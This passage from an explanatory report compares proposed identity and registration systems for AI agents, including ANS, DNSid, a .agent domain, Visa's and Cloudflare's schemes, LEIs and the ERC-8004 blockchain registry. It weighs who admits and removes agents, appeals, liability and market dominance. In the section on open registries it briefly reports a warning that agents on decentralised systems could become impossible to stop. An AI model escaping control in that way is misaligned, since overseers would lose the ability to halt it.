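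DNSid lets each domain's owner list its own agents. This leaves less power for anyone to abuse, but nobody screens out fraudsters. As with ANS, a look-alike domain can have a valid record, and the record of an agent on a hosting platform's domain identifies only the platform.

A company can create any number of names under a domain it already owns, so DNSid wouldn't lead to a new domain sale for every agent. It might lead to more renewals, though, because a company has to keep the domain to keep a retired agent's records available. The draft, by Ihsanullah, expires on 31 December, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted it.

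A third plan is for a new domain ending, .agent. In August 2026, Open Agent Registry, Inc. applied for it to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. The company would run the registry, while a separate nonprofit foundation would decide who could have a name and which names to reserve. According to Agent Community's *Governance*, the applicant has written these commitments into its proposed contract. If ICANN approved them, it could enforce them, and they would bind any later operator.

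That is firmer than a promise in a press release, though ICANN has not approved the application. The foundation's board also includes Elliot Noss, a former head of the domain company Tucows, who is developing another agent identity system, Groundmark. A board member with a competing project may bring useful experience but should probably not vote on rules that affect that project.

### Payment and network companies

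In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature with a public key from Visa's directory. This lets the shop distinguish a customer's agent from an unknown program copying the shop's prices.

Visa has a strong reason to keep out fraudulent agents, because disputed payments cost its banks and merchants money and make cards less attractive. It also earns more when agents make more card payments. A rule that agents must offer a card at checkout, for example, could look like consumer protection while excluding agents that steer shoppers towards cheaper bank transfers. (Visa has not, as far as is known, adopted such a rule.)

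Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents" in August 2025. Operators apply to have their agents included, and the agents sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. Websites that use Cloudflare can treat these agents differently from other automated traffic. Roughly a fifth of all websites use its network, so even a default setting could determine whether an unlisted agent can reach much of the web. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, and strict admission would leave more traffic for that product to block.

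Cloudflare also backs ANS, which its technology chief, Dane Knecht, carefully called "one way to address the security and identity challenge" in a statement published by the Linux Foundation (2026). Cloudflare has its own list, and a backer can help write an open standard while still sending its customers to its own product.

### Standards bodies and governments

Standards bodies usually decide what a registry entry should contain, not which agents are honest. In July 2026, the IETF held a special session on finding agents through DNS, but it had not formed a working group by September, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. Four employees of Verisign, which runs .com, had proposed two new types of DNS record, one describing how to connect to an agent and the other listing the domains that have these descriptions.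 The IETF could make one format the standard, but it has no staff to investigate a supplier that cheats its customers.

The FIDO Alliance focuses on human approval. Its head, Andrew Shikiar, wants a merchant to be able to verify that a person authorised an agent, how much the agent may spend, and that the person can withdraw permission. That person could then stop the agent without waiting for a registry, which may take days to investigate a complaint. This wouldn't protect a buyer from a supplier that approved its own agent's fraud. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes another open identity framework, so choosing a common standard may take time.

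*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the foundation that oversees Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), among the organisations building trust systems for agents. GLEIF accredits competing issuers, which check companies against official records. A company can change issuers and keep its LEI. The issuers have some incentive to be lenient because applicants pay them, but GLEIF can withdraw their accreditation. No one yet has that power under ANS.

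Governments could require registration by law. Courtney and colleagues see signs of this in a request by NIST, the US standards agency, for comments on agent security, and in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, but they overstate the evidence. The request doesn't commit NIST to anything, and Article 50 mainly requires people to be told that they are dealing with AI, not who is responsible for it.

Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, called in August for a common identity system that would include agents. The government had no unified system across its agencies, and his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa was concerned with what agents could do with data inside government systems, so his proposal resembles a staff pass more than a public register.

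A government has courts to hear appeals and taxes to pay for checks. It also has a reason besides fraud to require strict identification, because a register of who runs which agent, such as China's, is useful for surveillance.

### Registries that admit everyone

Nobody can refuse an applicant to ERC-8004, the open blockchain registry, or expel a dishonest one. Allen and colleagues describe resistance to censorship as a distinctive feature of blockchains. It may be the most important feature for an agent's operator in a country with a hostile government, but it also protects fraudsters. Allen and colleagues also warn that agents combined with decentralised systems could become impossible to stop.

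Services that choose which registry entries to display may become gatekeepers themselves. An unrelated project on the Solana blockchain, which also uses the initials ANS, advertises that nobody can revoke an identity. But the sample search in ANS Protocol's *How ANS Works* asks for verified agents only and returns one with a score of 85. An agent that never appears in search results is not much better off than one that has been expelled, even if nobody can revoke its identity. Allen and colleagues repeat a common criticism that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

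| System | Who admits an agent | Who can remove it | Where to appeal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Any registration authority, after a domain check | That authority | Not settled | Not settled |
| DNSid | The domain's owner | The owner, or a company that can suspend the domain | The domain company | The owner, through domain fees |
| .agent (proposed) | The registry, under the foundation's rules | The registry | ICANN, for breaches of contract | Probably whoever holds the name |
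| Visa's protocol | Visa | Visa | Visa | Banks and merchants, through card fees |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Websites that buy its services |
| LEI | An accredited issuer | The issuer | The issuer, then GLEIF | The company |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone can register | Nobody | Nowhere | Whoever registers, through transaction fees |

### One shared system or several

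Jared Sine of GoDaddy argues for a shared system. If each large company builds its own, Sine says, its agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. A small shop would have to register with every company's system or lose the customers who use the ones it left out. Expulsion from a shared system is also harder to escape, because a dishonest supplier can't just register with a competing one.

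Sine's argument supports a common format better than a common operator. Shops could read every registry's records in the same way even if twenty companies kept them. DNS is the usual example, and one of ANS's backers, quoted by the Linux Foundation, says it succeeded because "no single operator owns it". That is true of DNS as a whole, which has many operators using a common format. But ICANN coordinates the system and decides which new domain endings can exist, and some operators have no competitor for the names they manage. Verisign, for example, is the only company that runs the registry for .com.

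Having several registries protects honest applicants from one registry's mistakes, but gives dishonest applicants more chances. Suppose that each of *n* registries wrongly rejects an honest agent with probability *e* and wrongly accepts a fraudulent one with probability *f*. If relying parties accept an entry in any of them, an honest agent is shut out with probability *e*ⁿ, and a fraudulent one gets in somewhere with probability

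1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With error rates of 5%, a single registry would reject 5% of honest agents and accept 5% of fraudulent ones. With five registries, an honest agent that applies to all of them has about one chance in three million of being rejected by every one, but a fraudulent agent that does the same has a 23% chance of being accepted by at least one. A relying party could require entries in two registries before a large payment. The fraudulent agent's chance of qualifying would then fall to about 2%, while an honest agent's chance of failing to qualify would still be only about one in 33,000.

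These figures assume that the registries make mistakes independently. If all five buy identity checks from the same company and one accepts a forged passport, the others probably will too. Two registrations also cost an honest newcomer twice as much, so requiring both makes sense only when the stakes are high.

### How an open standard can produce one dominant operator

Infoblox's legal chief, Wei Chen, praised ANS in the Linux Foundation's June announcement for having "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Anyone can download the software and, according to It's FOSS, start a complete test system in about a minute. But a new registry also needs relying parties to accept its entries. They have little reason to check a registry that lists hardly any agents, and agents have little reason to register with one that nobody checks. Whichever registry gets ahead therefore tends to stay ahead,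 even if a newcomer has lower fees or better checks.

Something similar happened with website certificates. Any certificate authority can use the protocol that ANS uses to test control of a domain, yet Let's Encrypt, which helped create it, became by far the largest issuer. This did little harm to site owners because Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit that charges nothing. A company that earned money from every agent would have more opportunity to exploit the same position.

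Default settings strengthen the leader. Once ANS has many registration authorities, its developer kit would fetch a shared list of the "compliant" ones. Most developers would probably accept it, so whoever decided what counted as compliant would decide which authorities got customers.

A company can also secure a default position outside the registry. In September 2026, DigiCert began selling AI Trust Manager, a product for identifying and controlling agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *DigiCert launches AI Trust Manager for agent control*). About a week later, DigiCert was connecting it to OpenShell, the software in which agents run on NVIDIA's new safety platform (Veloso, 2026, *DigiCert adds identity controls for NVIDIA AI agents*). Companies that choose NVIDIA's platform for other reasons may end up with DigiCert's identity system because it is already connected.

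Scoring favours large operators even more than registration does. Suppose a good supplier fails to deliver 1% of orders and a worse one 2%. There is a 13% chance that a new scoring service that has seen only 100 orders from the worse supplier has seen no failures. A payment company with 10,000 orders from each would expect about 100 failures from one and 200 from the other, and could easily tell them apart.

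Competitors can copy the public registration log but not the records of payments and disputes, most of which belong to banks, card networks and marketplaces. The most accurate scores may therefore come from a payment company that also profits from the orders it recommends.

### What the checks would catch

ANS separates registration from scoring, which should stop a registration authority from selling good scores. *Agent Name Service*, the design document, states that the authority doesn't rate agents, but it also allows one organisation to fill more than one role. GoDaddy could therefore register agents, score them and run the directory in which higher scores bring better placement. The separation would protect people only if different companies did these jobs, and the scorer should not depend on fees from the agents it scores. Credit-rating agencies had that conflict of interest before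 the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

Several independent logs would make it harder for a registrar to hide a false registration, but they wouldn't expose an unfair refusal. In ANS, an application enters the public log only when the agent becomes active, so a registrar could reject every competitor's agent, or keep each one waiting for a month, without leaving evidence in the log.

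Detecting this would require registrars to publish how many applications they refuse, how long decisions take and the reasons they give. An auditor could also submit matched applications, some from the registrar's own customers and some from its competitors' customers, as well as false applications to see whether the registrar catches them. DigiNotar passed conventional audits, so tests like these would be more informative than another review of written procedures. Outside inspection has already been useful for ANS. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found the reference software using mock cryptography for demonstration.

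Groundmark would require every identity service to publish how it verifies an agent's operator, according to Domain Brief. Those relying on the services could then see, for example, that one had checked a company's official records and another had only sent an email. Publishing these rules is less risky than publishing a scoring formula, because a fraudster who knows that a service checks the company register still has to get a company into that register.

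Portable records let dissatisfied operators leave. ANS supports this when an agent has its own domain, because the owner can keep the name and its public history. An agent on a hosting platform's domain can't take its name with it. The internal codes that ANS assigns to agents and their providers have meaning only within the authority that issued them, so another authority would need an LEI or a similar identifier to confirm that the old and new entries belong to the same company.

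An operator that depends on its reputation may need a quick appeal more than a new registrar. ANS's safeguards against false alarms help an operator that a monitor has falsely accused, but not one that disagrees with the registrar. For ordinary breaches, a fair registrar would notify the operator, show it the evidence and let someone outside the registrar decide before removal. When an agent is stealing money, the registrar would have to suspend it first and hear the appeal within days.

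Mastercard's MATCH list shows what can go wrong without such a procedure. It records merchants whose banks have closed their accounts for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputes, and other banks consult it before accepting a merchant. An entry normally stays for five years, and a merchant who wants it removed earlier usually has to persuade the bank that made it. With a similar list for agents, one bank's mistake could put a small supplier out of business.

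### Liability and competition law

Registrars would check applicants more carefully if they had to pay for some of the resulting fraud. Suppose that a check costs *c* per applicant, a share π of applicants are fraudulent, each would steal *L*, and the registrar has to repay a share *s* of the losses. If the check catches every fraud, the registrar saves money by doing it when

*c* < *s*π*L*.

If one applicant in 1,000 is fraudulent and each fraudulent applicant puts $50,000 at risk, the expected loss is $50 per applicant. A $20 check is therefore worth its cost to the market as a whole, but only a registrar that bears more than 40% of the losses will pay for it. A registrar with no liability gains nothing from the check except perhaps a better reputation.

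Card networks used liability in this way in the United States in 2015. When someone paid with a counterfeit card, the loss generally fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip technology, which gave both a reason to replace their old equipment. A registrar can't judge whether every translation or legal opinion is sound, so its liability should probably cover only what it claims to verify, such as the company's name. Unlimited liability would drive out small registrars and leave only those with the largest balance sheets.

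Competition law can restrain a dominant registry, but it works slowly. European publishers waited about 21 months for relief from Google's stricter rule on rented sections of websites. Many small agent companies would not survive that long without customers. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to very large platforms, and its usual threshold includes 45 million monthly users in the EU. A new registry could become indispensable to suppliers' agents well before reaching that size.

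### Who could remove a bad registrar

The companies behind widely used agents are the closest equivalents of the browser makers that removed Symantec and Entrust. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could decide which registries its agents accept, and most users would never change the setting. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed the first projects of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now hosts the main protocols that agents use to communicate.

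A single large maker of agents might be enough to make suppliers leave a registrar. Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from orders placed by agents, including $20,000 from one maker's agents. If that maker stops accepting the supplier's registrar, the supplier loses the $20,000 a year and will almost certainly register elsewhere, provided it can take its reputation along. If it would have to start again with no history, it may stay and complain instead, as Symantec's customers did.

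An orderly removal would also protect suppliers that did nothing wrong. Agent makers could copy the method used against Entrust by accepting entries logged before a certain date and rejecting later ones. The domain industry set another precedent in 2007, when ICANN ended the accreditation of the registrar RegisterFly and hundreds of thousands of names moved to GoDaddy so their owners could keep them.

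However, agent makers would have less control than browser makers, because a company can build an agent from one maker's model, another's software and a third's payment system, and choose its own list of registries. Such companies might copy a popular list without following its updates. Removing a bad registrar from that list could then protect users of consumer assistants while many business agents continued to accept it. Visa and Cloudflare could partly close this gap by refusing payments or traffic, whichever model an agent used.

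The makers would also have a stronger conflict of interest than browser makers usually do. A company that sells a shopping agent may compete with thousands of the agents in a registry, and it could cut off many of them at once by removing the registrar. If the makers agreed to exclude a registrar, their agreement could face a legal challenge as a group boycott. It would be safer for each maker to decide separately under published criteria, make the evidence public, and let an outside body hear appeals. The registrar's customers should also be able to move to another registrar before the cut-off, since they had no part in its failures.
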